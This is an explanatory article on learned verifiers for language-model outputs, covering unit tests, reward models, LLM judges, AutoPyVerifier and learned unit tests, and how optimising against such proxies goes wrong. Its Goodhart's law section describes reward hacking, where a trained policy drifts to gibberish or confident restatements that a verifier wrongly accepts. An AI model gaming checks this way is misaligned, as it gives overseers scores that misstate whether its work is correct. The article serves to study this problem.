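# Learned verifiers for language model outputs: filtering, reranking, repair, reward, and the risk of optimising a proxy

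## What a verifier is and what it stands in for

A verifier is any procedure that takes a task and a language model's output and returns a score or a verdict, such as "correct" or "incorrect". Developers need verifiers because language models can write answers much faster than people can read them, and many of those answers look right but are wrong. Some verifiers are hand-written programs. To build a learned verifier, developers collect outputs, label each one as good or bad, and then train a model or derive a short program that reproduces the labels.

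A verifier can accept a wrong answer, as the unit tests do for one problem in HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. The problem asks for a function that returns the distinct elements common to two lists, in sorted order. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) prints a ChatGPT solution that finds the common elements, sorts them, and then turns the sorted list back into a set, which in Python keeps no order. Three of the benchmark's test inputs are [4,3,2,8] with an empty list, [5,3,2,8] with [3,2], and [4,3,2,8] with [3,2,4]. On all three, the numbers happen to come out of the set in ascending order, so the function passes. It fails on [6,8,1] with [6,8,1], but no test in the benchmark covers a similar case.

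Such cases are common enough to change results. HumanEval has fewer than ten tests per problem on average. When Liu and colleagues raised the average to about 764 and re-ran 26 models, measured success rates fell by as much as 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on the number of attempts allowed. *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (2024) reports 19 solutions, found by manual checking, that pass every original test but are not fully correct, including one that fails when x is 0. Researchers still use the enlarged set, HumanEval+, for this reason. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), for example, uses it to score every condition of its experiment.

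### The terms

The *generator* is the language model that produces the answers. The *target objective* is what the designers want an answer to satisfy, here that the function does what the problem asks on every valid input. The unit tests are the verifier, and they stand in for the target objective because nobody can run a function on every input. An *accepted error*, or false positive, is a wrong output that the verifier accepts.

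Whether an output counts as an accepted error depends on how the designers define the target. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) uses a separate term, "slow positives", for programs that give correct answers and pass despite exceeding the problem's time or memory limits. In mathematics, a checker that compares only final answers will accept a correct number that a model reached by bad reasoning. This is an error only if the target is a sound solution rather than the number alone. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that correct answers with bad reasoning become more frequent as the benchmark gets harder.

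An *oracle* is a check that an experiment treats as the truth about the target objective, though the check may itself be wrong. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used HumanEval's original tests as the verifier and the enlarged tests as the oracle. If the enlarged tests also miss errors, the gaps the paper reports are too small. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, used GPT-4o as an oracle for mathematics after comparing it with two human annotators on 1,000 examples. Agreement was high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), which makes GPT-4o a reasonable oracle for answers like those they sampled. Even reference solutions can be unreliable oracles, since Liu and colleagues found mistakes in some of HumanEval's.

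Given an oracle, one can measure a verifier. Write $V(x,r)=1$ when the verifier accepts response $r$ to task $x$, and $0$ when it rejects it. Three quantities matter:

- the *true positive rate*, $t = \Pr(V=1 \mid \text{correct})$, is the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts (also called recall);
- the *false positive rate*, $f = \Pr(V=1 \mid \text{wrong})$, is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts;
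- *precision*, $\Pr(\text{correct} \mid V=1)$, is the share of accepted outputs that are correct.

The first two measures describe how often the verifier accepts or rejects an answer, given whether that answer is actually correct. Precision is the probability that an accepted answer is correct, which is what a user needs to know when deciding whether to trust it. Researchers use these terms loosely. Stroebl and colleagues write of false positive rates, but their central quantity is the probability that a solution is correct given that it passes, which is precision.

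### Learned or hand-written, executable or model-based

Where a verifier came from is a separate question from what runs when it delivers a verdict. People often mix the two up by talking as if a verifier were either a dependable hand-written program or a fallible trained model.

Whether a verifier is learned is separate from whether it is a model or a program. Unit tests are hand-written programs, and a language model fine-tuned on graded answers is a learned model. But a developer can also prompt a general-purpose model to grade answers without fitting it to labelled outputs for the task. A program can also be learned, as in *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026). The method starts from a model's outputs and their labels, has a language model rather than a person write small Python functions, and searches through revisions for a set of one to six functions whose joint verdict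 best matches the labels.

An executable verifier gives the same verdict every time it runs on the same input. This makes it easy to inspect and debug, but it doesn't make it right. ChatGPT's unordered function would pass HumanEval's tests on the thousandth run as on the first. Hand-written tests can also be plain wrong: *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) shows a task from MBPP, another Python benchmark, in which one test demands an incorrect result and the tests as a whole still let a faulty solution through. (The repeatability of AutoPyVerifier's functions has a limit of its own. A separate extraction step, with its own model prompt, first pulls fields such as the final answer out of the text, and the functions are only as steady as those fields.)

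Hand-written programs also reject correct answers. Huang and colleagues tested three popular checkers that use fixed rules to compare a model's mathematical answer with a reference answer. Precision was above 99%, but the checkers rejected about 14% of correct answers on average, because no list of rules covers every way of writing the same quantity, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes".

Acceptance by some programs does carry a guarantee. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, class proof assistants such as Lean as sound, deterministic verifiers, meaning that if the assistant accepts a proof, the formal statement follows. This soundness comes from the logic the program implements and covers only the formal statement, so a person who mistranslates a problem into Lean can end up with a valid proof of a different statement.

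### The same verifier, two generators

Take a verifier with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$. It is tempting to call it "90% accurate" and to suppose that nine in ten accepted answers are correct. How many really are depends on the share $p$ of the generator's answers that were correct to begin with:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

For 1,000 answers from each of two generators, the counts are as follows.

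| Share of answers correct | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 180 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 180/260, about 0.69 |
| 2% | 18 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 18/116, about 0.16 |

The verifier is the same across the rows. In the second, there are so many wrong answers that the 10% it accepts far outnumber the correct ones. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by $t/f$, which is 9 here, so very poor odds remain poor. Raising the true positive rate to 1 would lift precision in the second row only to 0.17, while lowering the false positive rate from 10% to about 0.8% would bring it back to 0.69.

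In practice $t$ and $f$ also vary, though they have been held fixed so far. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers to several thousand problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, without showing the judges the reference answers. Judges recognised correct answers more often on easy problems than on hard ones. Wrong answers were harder to detect when they came from strong generators than from weak ones, but detection had no consistent relation to problem difficulty.

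That seems to conflict with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that, with the same unit tests, the accepted solutions of weaker models are wrong more often. Part of the difference may lie in the verifiers, since unit tests and model judges miss different things. But both findings can be true, because a strong model's errors can be harder to catch and also far less frequent. Suppose a strong generator is right 60% of the time and the verifier accepts 30% of its mistakes, with $t$ still at 0.9. Precision is then 0.54/0.66, or about 0.82, compared with 0.69 for the weaker generator, even though the verifier accepts only 10% of the weaker generator's mistakes.

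The accuracy of learned programs also depends on which model produced the outputs. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka learned checks from the outputs of GPT-4.1 and applied them unchanged to those of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. On ComplexFuncBench, a benchmark of multi-step function calls, one set of checks had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 85.1 on the first model's outputs and 49.7 on the second's. The unrefined first draft of those checks did at least as well on the second model's outputs. Other sets transferred well, and a few scored higher on the new model. Because F1 also shifts with the share of correct answers, the drop does not necessarily mean that the checks were merely fitted to patterns specific to GPT-4.1. Still, a verifier's score applies only to the task and generator it was measured on, so it has to be measured again when the generator changes.

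### Four uses, in rough order of pressure

A verifier that only assesses finished answers does not change them. Once a system uses the verdicts for filtering, reranking, repair or reward, it starts to favour outputs that the verifier rates highly. The strength of this effect differs among the four uses.

1. *Filtering* discards the sampled answers that the verifier rejects.
2. *Reranking*, or best-of-N, samples N answers and returns the one that the verifier scores highest.
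3. *Repair* hands the verifier's objections back to the generator, which rewrites the answer, often over several rounds.
4. *Reward* makes the verdict a training signal in reinforcement learning, which adjusts the generator (now called the policy) toward outputs that score well.

A 2022 OpenAI post on the mathematics of best-of-n sampling quantifies part of this order. It measures optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how far, in units called nats, the outputs have moved from what the generator would have produced unaided. For filtering, the divergence is minus the natural logarithm of the share of answers that pass, or about 1.35 nats for the verifier in the first row of the table, which accepts 26% of answers. For best-of-n, it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which grows very slowly, from about 0.6 nats at n = 4 to 3.2 at n = 64. In OpenAI's experiments on tasks such as summarisation,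 reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Reranking would need n of about 60,000 to reach the same divergence.

This order is rough. A strict filter can apply more optimisation pressure than best-of-4, and repair has no comparable formula. Repair ranks above reranking because the verifier's objections steer the generator toward a passing answer, whereas reranking depends on the generator happening to produce one. The post also warns that equal amounts of divergence may not have equal effects.

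### Goodhart's law

The general worry about acting on a stand-in is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. While an adviser at the Bank of England, he noticed that the equations economists had estimated for the demand for money broke down in most developed countries in the disturbed years 1972–74. Money has several definitions, and almost everywhere the equation that failed worst was the one for the definition the central bank had chosen as its indicator. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the "law" began as a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. It holds that when a government relies on a statistical regularity for control, the regularity collapses. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it the popular wording in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes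 a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Measured values of $t$ and $f$ describe a particular collection of outputs, and optimisation changes that collection. Suppose the earlier verifier with $f = 0.1$ accepts a wrong answer only when it ends with a confident restatement of the question, as one wrong answer in ten does. If training rewards the verdict, answers with that ending earn reward whether or not they are right, and they become more common. Once every wrong answer ends that way, $f$ is 1. Precision drops from 0.69 to 0.18/0.98, or about 0.18, even if the generator is still right 20% of the time and the verifier is unchanged.

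Models can improve by training against imperfect checks, so the law is too strong as a universal statement. Huang and colleagues raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics benchmarks from 41.0 to 57.3 with a reward that combined fixed rules and a small general-purpose model. They then fine-tuned a model of the same kind to be a better verifier. On answers the rules had not accepted, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62, but it did worse as a training target. After about 450 training iterations, the reward from the tuned verifier surged while the oracle's reward went on to fall steeply, because the policy had drifted to answers consisting of a single opening brace or a long run of gibberish, which the verifier accepted.

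## How verifiers are learned from labelled outputs

Developers fit most learned verifiers by adjusting a neural network's weights until its scores agree with the labels, and a few by having a language model rewrite a program until its verdicts agree. Either way, the result predicts the labels, and the labels are only as good as the process that produced them. If a grader marks answers wrong for putting bullet points in bold, a well-fitted verifier will reject bold bullet points. (One learned program described below does exactly this.)

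### Trained models

Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method that later work on mathematics followed in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They sampled many solutions to each school-level problem, labelled a solution as correct if its final number matched the known answer, and trained a model to predict that label from the problem and the whole solution. Nobody has to read the solutions to label them this way, but a solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning is also labelled correct. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues had people label the individual steps of each solution, then trained a model, known as a process reward model, to score the steps one at a time. This model can locate a mistake, but the labelling takes far more human work.

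A recent version of the whole-solution classifier comes from Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*. It is a single transformer layer that reads the generator's internal activations for the tokens of each final answer and outputs a probability $\hat y$ that the answer is correct. Training minimises the binary cross-entropy against the label $y$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

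$$-\,y\log\hat y-(1-y)\log(1-\hat y)$$

Scoring a wrong answer 0.9 gives a loss of 2.3, while scoring it 0.6 gives a loss of 0.9. If three in ten answers of some recognisable kind are correct, the average loss is lowest when the network scores answers of that kind 0.3. Minimising the loss therefore trains the network to give accurate probabilities as well as correct rankings.

This verifier is new in that it reads all the sampled answers to a problem together. Agreement among samples is evidence about which answer is right, and a classifier that sees one solution at a time cannot use it. On hard mathematics benchmarks, choosing among 64 samples this way improved accuracy by up to 6% relative to strong baselines. Scoring 16 answers takes about 0.006 seconds, compared with about 130 seconds for a prompted language model that reads the 16 solutions and picks one. But the verifier reads one generator's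 activations, so developers would have to retrain it for another generator.

A generative verifier writes a critique of the solution that ends with "Yes" or "No", and the probability of "Yes" is the score. Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025), in *T1*, trained small models to do this by fine-tuning them on critiques written by a larger model. The labels therefore come from another model, and the small models can learn its errors. The small models also remained bad at arithmetic. When a 1-billion-parameter model checked calculations with three-digit numbers, its accuracy fell sharply as the calculations grew longer, and letting it write and run code removed most of the drop. T1 therefore checks solutions with a tool before the trained model scores them. It returns the solution with the highest $f \times s$, where $f$ is 1 if the solution passes the tool check and 0 if it does not, and $s$ is the trained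 model's score. With this method and repeated sampling, the 1-billion-parameter model beat an 8-billion-parameter one on the MATH benchmark.

### Scores from token probabilities

Developers who prompt a general-purpose model to grade answers usually ask for a whole-number score, which discards much of what the model computed. Before writing a score, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose that for one solution it assigns 0.9 to "5" and 0.1 to "4", and for another 0.6 to "5" and 0.4 to "4". Both solutions receive a 5, so their scores don't show that the model favoured the first.

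Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, published in July, take the average over those probabilities instead. The two solutions then score 4.9 and 4.6, and the tie disappears. For one criterion $c$ and a single evaluation, the score of a response $r$ to a task $x$ is

$$s_c(x,r)=\sum_{g=1}^{G}\phi(v_g)\,p(v_g\mid x,c,r)$$

Here $v_1,\dots,v_G$ are the score tokens, and $\phi(v_g)$ is the number that $v_g$ stands for. The final score is the mean of $s_c$ over all criteria and repeated evaluations. The standard setting uses 20 score levels, eight repetitions and three criteria: whether the work meets the specification, whether its final output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure. A person chooses the criteria. The prompt contains two responses side by side, and the model scores each one. The method fits nothing to labelled outputs, so strictly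 it is not a learned verifier.

The scoring rule has a large effect on ties. In one example, an agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. One attempt compared the old and new outputs on the real database, while the other checked against an altered copy and failed the hidden test. Kwok and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the two attempts against each other 100 times under each scoring rule.

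| Scoring rule | Right attempt higher | Tie | Wrong attempt higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely score, 5 levels | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Average score, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Average score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

Averaging helps if a system has to pick one of the two. Breaking the 88 ties by coin toss would give the whole-number judge 56 correct choices, fewer than either averaged version. The comparison is less clear if the system can abstain, because the whole-number judge was never wrong when it scored the two differently, while the averaged scores were wrong 23 to 31 times.

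On a larger sample of attempts at Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, accuracy at ranking a correct attempt above an incorrect one rose from 73.1% at the coarsest setting to 77.5% with 20 levels. Averaging three criteria gave 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for each criterion alone. Each additional repetition helped less, because repetition averages out random variation but not consistent bias.

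Some of the reported advantage comes from how ties are counted. The public interfaces to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 do not return token probabilities, so Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write an analysis and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to supply the probabilities for an averaged score. This workaround ranked 80.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores. But the whole-number scores tied on 10.9% of pairs, and every tie was counted as a failure. Breaking the ties at random would raise 74.9% to about 80.4%, roughly the same as the workaround. The comparison is imperfect because a weaker model produced the averaged scores, but it provides no evidence that averaging added information about the tied pairs.

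As a way of choosing among finished attempts, the method gives moderate gains:

- On Terminal-Bench V2, GPT-5.5 solved 83.1% of tasks on a single attempt. Choosing among five attempts with the verifier gave 86.5%, and a perfect choice would have given 92.1%. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so the gain is about three tasks.
- On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the verifier chose among one attempt each from three models and reached 78.2%. The best of the three models alone scored 76.8%.
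- On MedAgentBench, a set of tasks in simulated patient records, the result rose from 70.2% to 73.3%.
- On pairs of robot videos, the verifier picked the one showing more progress 87.4% of the time, against 81.4% for the best model trained specifically for robotics.

The robotics result suggests that a strong general model with a good scoring rule can beat a verifier trained on tens of thousands of examples. Kwok and colleagues also used the scores as a training reward alongside the ordinary one.

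### AutoPyVerifier: searching for a program

It is hard to inspect why a neural verifier gave a particular verdict. AutoPyVerifier, which Pezeshkpour and Hruschka released in April 2026, learns a verifier made of readable Python functions. It takes a task description and a development set of triples $(x_i, y_i, \ell_i)$, each containing a task, a model's output and a label. It returns a set $V$ of functions that each output true or false, and a rule for combining their results. The usual rule accepts an output only if every function returns true. In the experiments, GPT-4.1 wrote the outputs and each benchmark's grader supplied the labels.

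The prompt lets a function import only a few standard modules, such as those for arithmetic and text matching. The function cannot open files, use the network or run other code, so it cannot execute a program it is judging. The prompt also forbids copying labels from the development set, but a model can still copy other details. An early set of functions for LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, rejects any program that contains the line `for last_diff in dp[j]`, which almost certainly came from a particular labelled example.

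The search begins when a language model writes up to three initial sets. Each set becomes a node in a directed acyclic graph, a network of arrows without loops in which an arrow runs from a set to its revision. At each of 20 steps, the search picks the node with the highest value of

$$\text{acq}(n)=\text{F1}(n)+\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log(1+T)}{1+e(n)}}-\beta\,|V(n)|+\gamma\,\text{Feas}(n)$$

and asks for up to three revisions of it.

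$\text{F1}(n)$ is the agreement between the set's verdicts and the labels. The square root is an exploration bonus, where $T$ counts all the node visits so far and $e(n)$ counts how often the search has already expanded this node. The bonus shrinks each time the search returns to a node, which steers effort toward sets it has neglected. $|V(n)|$ is the number of functions, so larger sets pay a penalty. $\text{Feas}(n)$ is 1 if the set correctly identifies more than half of the good outputs and more than half of the bad ones, and 0 otherwise. This term favours sets that do more than give everything the same verdict. (The options in Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's released code describe a somewhat different test, based on how often acceptances and rejections are right.)

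In an example with $\alpha=\beta=\gamma=0.1$, $T=9$ and F1 on a scale from 0 to 1, one node has an F1 of 0.60, three functions and two earlier expansions. Another has an F1 of 0.50, two functions and no expansions. Both pass the feasibility test. The first scores $0.60+0.09-0.30+0.10=0.49$ and the second $0.50+0.15-0.20+0.10=0.55$, so the search expands the second node despite its lower F1. At this setting, an extra function lowers the score as much as a ten-point drop in F1. At the highest setting tried, $\beta=1$, hardly any improvement in F1 could offset an extra function. This penalty only guides the search. The final choice is the set with the best F1, and size matters only between sets with comparable F1.

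The penalty is also easy to get around, because it counts functions and ignores their length. The set printed for IFBench, a benchmark of unusual formatting instructions, packs about thirty checks into a single function. One check rejects answers with bold bullet points, and a comment in the code gives the reason, which is that the grader's parser fails on them. That check improves agreement with the labels even if a user who asked for bullet points wouldn't object to bold ones.

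Each revision takes two calls to a language model. The first call, to a "critic", includes the current code, its statistics, and up to ten randomly chosen accepted errors and ten wrong rejections. The critic lists the loopholes behind the accepted errors, the restrictions behind the wrong rejections, checks that do little, information the functions lack, and suggested edits. The second call, to a "modifier", includes the same code and examples and the critic's diagnosis, and returns the revised sets. The search then scores each revision on the whole development set and adds it to the graph.

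### What a revised set checks

The appendix shows the first and last sets from the most successful search on AIME, a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The two sets may be several revisions apart, but the change is easy to follow.

In the initial set, one function checks for a readable final answer, and another compares that answer with the numbers in the last eight lines of the solution. A third compares it with a "reference answer", but the combining rule ignores the result. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 240, but GPT-4.1 derives 204 and puts that in the final box. The answer is readable and matches the line above it, so it passes under the printed rule. A critic shown several such cases would have an obvious loophole to report.

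In the final set, an answer has to pass three functions:

1. The final answer must match the reference answer.
2. The solution must not state several different final answers.
3. The text must not look unfinished or repetitive. For example, the function rejects a solution that contains "already tried" five times or the word "try" twelve times.

The answer 204 now fails, but only because of the first function. Without the reference, the set of functions can be used to check only whether a solution is tidy, consistent and complete. Those features correlate with correctness in GPT-4.1's outputs, but a neat solution with one error has all of them, and a correct solution that records many failed attempts may lack one. Searching over text patterns would not give the program a way to calculate the correct answer, 240.

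What the functions verify depends largely on where the reference answer comes from, which Pezeshkpour and Hruschka do not state. The Python functions read this answer from a field that the extraction step fills in, rather than computing it themselves. If developers supplied the benchmark's answer in that field, the first function would largely repeat the grader's comparison. If the extracting model worked out the answer itself, verification would depend on that model's mathematical ability, and the code would only compare two numbers.

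The verdicts are only partly deterministic because a language model fills in the fields, and a verdict can depend heavily on what it enters. For example, one function in the final LiveCodeBench set reads the number of sample tests passed and the number available from fields, and accepts the program if the two are equal or the fields are empty. The function cannot run the tests itself, so unless developers attach real test results to the example, the counts are a language model's estimates. Another function in the set rejects programs whose text includes phrases such as "probably", "maybe" or "but that's too slow". Such comments are good evidence that GPT-4.1 went wrong while writing the program, but deleting them would not fix it.

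The best set of learned checks for ComplexFuncBench, whose tasks involve booking travel, is less shallow. It matches words in the request to the functions a correct answer should have called, and requires at least one of those calls to have succeeded. It also rejects a conversation that ends with a confident reply straight after a failed call. These are sensible conditions for a completed booking, but they do not establish that the agent booked the right hotel.

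### AutoPyVerifier's scores

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka ran the whole process with five language models, each writing and revising its own functions. The table below gives the F1 scores of the initial and final sets of functions for three of these models. "Search data" means GPT-4.1's outputs, and "transfer" means Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's outputs, on which the same functions ran unchanged.

| Model writing the functions | Benchmark | Search data | Transfer |
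|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | AIME | 38.8 → 80.1 | 50.1 → 74.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | LiveCodeBench | 47.4 → 79.6 | 43.9 → 78.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | ComplexFuncBench | 30.1 → 85.1 | 49.7 → 49.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | IFBench | 28.5 → 42.6 | 25.1 → 37.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | AIME | 46.7 → 62.5 | 66.1 → 77.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | LiveCodeBench | 38.6 → 64.0 | 41.2 → 58.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | ComplexFuncBench | 55.6 → 96.4 | 23.7 → 74.3 |
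| Gemini 3.1 Pro | IFBench | 29.4 → 81.5 | 25.1 → 79.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | AIME | 38.8 → 73.1 | 34.1 → 53.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | LiveCodeBench | 37.8 → 37.8 | 41.2 → 41.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | ComplexFuncBench | 27.7 → 54.0 | 49.7 → 49.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | IFBench | 39.5 → 59.1 | 41.5 → 63.1 |

On AIME, three of the five models wrote different programs that all initially scored exactly 38.8, probably because these programs gave every answer the same verdict.

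To see why, suppose the score is a macro-averaged F1, which the paper does not specify. This measure computes F1 once with correct answers as the class to detect and once with wrong answers as the class to detect, and takes the mean. GPT-4.1 solved 36.7% of the AIME problems, or 22 of 60. A program that rejects everything has an F1 of 0 on the correct answers. On the 38 wrong answers its precision is 38/60 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.776. The mean is 0.388. The same calculation works for the other benchmarks:

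| Benchmark | Correct outputs | Score if it rejects everything | Score if it accepts everything | Initial scores that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 22 of 60 | 38.8 | 26.8 | 38.8 (three models) |
| LiveCodeBench | 71 of 182 | 37.9 | 28.1 | 37.8 (two models) |
| ComplexFuncBench | 148 of 240 | 27.7 | 38.1 | 27.7 (two models) |
| IFBench | 104 of 300 | 39.5 | 25.7 | 39.5 and 25.7 (one model each) |

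Nine of the twenty initial scores are within a tenth of a point of what a constant verdict would score under macro-averaging. That is too many for coincidence, so the paper very probably used macro-averaging. GPT-5.4's initial AIME set is among the nine, even though its printed rule should accept many answers. One possible cause is that the rule treats a check with no result as a failure, so it would reject every answer if a single function did not run.

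GPT-5.4 gained 41.3 points on AIME, but its starting program was probably useless. A fair coin would have scored about 49 on the same data, and GPT-5.4's final score was about 31 points higher, which is still a substantial gain. Some of the smaller gains disappear in such comparisons. On IFBench, GPT-5.4 mini rose from 25.7 to 39.5, which is exactly the difference between accepting everything and rejecting everything. GPT-5.4's final score of 42.6 on IFBench is also below the coin's score, as is Claude Haiku 4.5's 37.8 on LiveCodeBench.

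The scores on the search data are also training scores, because the reported F1 comes from the same labelled outputs that the search used to revise the functions and choose the winner. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka ran 27 combinations of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for each model and benchmark and reported the best. With up to 63 sets per run, the winner on AIME could be the best of about 1,700 candidates on 60 examples. Many of those candidates are similar, so they are far from independent, but some of the winner's score will be luck. The instructions for the released code also describe one labelled file and no separate test set.

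The transfer scores are a better test, since the search did not use the labels on the second model's outputs. But the tasks were the same, so a function that happened to suit these 60 AIME problems, or the wording of these 300 IFBench instructions, would keep that advantage. None of the scores measure how the functions would do on new tasks.

With that limit, several sets transferred. Gemini 3.1 Pro's IFBench functions lost only two points, which makes sense for checks that count words or bullet points regardless of who wrote them. Results on AIME varied more. A set written by Gemini 3.1 Flash scored 51.5 on the search data and 91.6 on transfer. This is strange for a fixed program and could reflect a change in what the extracted fields contained.

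The macro-average may also explain why GPT-5.4 fell from 85.1 to 49.7 on ComplexFuncBench. Giving every output the same verdict scores 49.7 only when nearly all the outputs belong to one class. If Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite completed just 3 of the 240 tasks, a set of functions that rejected everything would be right about 237 of them and score 49.7. Six of the ten transfer scores for this benchmark are 49.7, which supports this explanation. If so, the test had almost no correct outputs to find, and the score is only weak evidence that the functions failed to generalise, though it doesn't show that they succeeded.

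Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also had GPT-5.4 sort the functions by type before and after the search. Checks for required items became less common, while checks of internal consistency and logical content became more common. Format checks were the largest group at the start and grew further. No search setting worked best everywhere. More exploration generally helped on AIME, while larger sets more often did better on LiveCodeBench.

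### Learned functions as tools

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka measured agreement with labels and also gave GPT-4.1 the best set for each benchmark as a tool. They added an instruction to draft a solution, run at least one check on the draft, and revise it if that seemed appropriate.

| Benchmark | Without tools | With tools | Extra tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 36.7% | 43.3% | 4 of 60 |
| LiveCodeBench | 39.0% | 42.9% | 7 of 182 |
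| ComplexFuncBench | 61.7% | 63.3% | 4 of 240 |
| IFBench | 34.7% | 51.7% | 51 of 300 |

The gain is most convincing on IFBench, because language models often miscount words or sentences in their own text, a program counts them reliably, and a failed check identifies something the model can fix. On the other benchmarks, the gains amount to a few tasks each. The comparison also has no control in which GPT-4.1 drafts and revises without the tools, so the extra look at the draft may account for part of the improvement. Since the tasks were again those used in the search, even the IFBench gain may be smaller on instructions with new wording. On AIME, the unexplained reference answer also matters, because a tool that compares a draft with the right answer, or with a stronger model's answer, reveals far more than a check of the draft's form would.

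Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also propose the learned functions for reranking and as a reward in reinforcement learning, but they tested neither.

### Learned unit tests

Another way to learn an executable verifier for code is to train a language model to write unit tests. The model writes new tests for each problem, and the program is run on them, whereas AutoPyVerifier produces one set of functions for a whole benchmark, and those functions inspect the program's text. Each test consists of an input and an expected output. The model has to get the output right only for the input it chose, which is often much easier than writing a program that works for all inputs.

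Models do not reliably write correct tests without training. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), for example, the share of tests asserting hallucinated behaviour ranged from about 14% to 22% across four models. Even a correct test is useless if every plausible program passes it. Training therefore has to reward tests that correct programs pass and wrong programs fail. *ATGen* (2025) prompts the model with a faulty program and requests a test that this program would fail and a correct one would pass.

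Xu, Zhang and colleagues (September 2026) found in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* that a small model almost never earned a reward when its tests had to be both sound and able to break a wrong program from the start of training. They therefore split the training into two stages. In the first, a test earns 1 if a known correct solution produces the expected output, and 0 if it doesn't or if the test copies an example from the problem statement. Once most of the model's tests are sound, the second stage also requires each test to break a particular wrong program. These programs come from the same model's recent attempts at the problems, so they change as the model improves.

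To choose among $N$ programs, Xu and colleagues have the model write a test for each, run every program on all the tests, and return the one that passes most. They prove a bound on the chance of choosing a wrong program. Let $\alpha$ now be the share of tests with a wrong expected output, and $\delta$ the share of tests that are sound and break a given wrong program (taking the wrong program that is hardest to break). If there is at least one correct program, the tests are independent and $\delta>\alpha$, then with $K$ tests

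$$\Pr(\text{wrong choice})\le (N-1)\,e^{-K(\delta-\alpha)^2/2}$$

The first stage is meant to lower $\alpha$ and the second to raise $\delta$, and both changes tighten the bound. At the scale of the experiments, however, the bound is too loose to be informative. With 16 programs, 16 tests and a margin $\delta-\alpha$ of 0.3, the right-hand side is about 7, while a probability can never exceed 1. Bringing it down to 5% would take about 127 tests.

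The measured results are better than the bound suggests. Xu and colleagues compared self-written tests with an existing reward model for selecting among 16 programs per problem on TACO, a collection of competitive programming problems. They left out the tests supplied with the problems.

| 7-billion-parameter model | Single program | Chosen by reward model | Chosen by its own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
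| Before training | 14.4% | 24.9% | 18.7% |
| After imitating verified examples | 18.9% | 27.5% | 27.3% |
| After two-stage training | 24.1% | 31.1% | 35.4% |

The model's own tests were a worse guide than the reward model before training and a better one afterwards. The imitation row is a useful control, because that model also learned from tests known to be sound and to make a wrong program fail. The two-stage model did better still, but it also wrote better programs, so the final column combines the gains from better tests and better programs. Unlike AutoPyVerifier's scores on its search data, these scores come from a validation set kept separate from the training problems.

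Two-stage training needs a correct solution for every training problem. *Code-A1* (2026) also uses such solutions to correct tests. When the model writes a good input with the wrong expected output, the training procedure keeps the input and replaces the output with the correct solution's output. This enriches the tests used to train the program writer, but it does not work for problems nobody has solved.

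*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CURE, a method that does not need to be given a correct solution but still needs some trusted tests. For each problem, one model writes a batch of programs and a batch of new tests. CURE uses the trusted tests to sort the programs into correct and wrong, then uses the sorted programs to grade the new tests. If every correct program passes a new test, the test's reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it. If any correct program fails the test, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it.

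The scheme penalises a bad test according to how much it would harm the choice among programs. Suppose a batch holds 6 correct programs and 10 wrong ones. A test that all 6 correct programs pass and 7 wrong ones fail earns 7. A trivial test that every program passes earns 0. A test with a mistaken expected output that only 4 wrong programs produce earns −4, because it would move those four up the ranking. A mistaken test that every program fails also earns 0, which is reasonable because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

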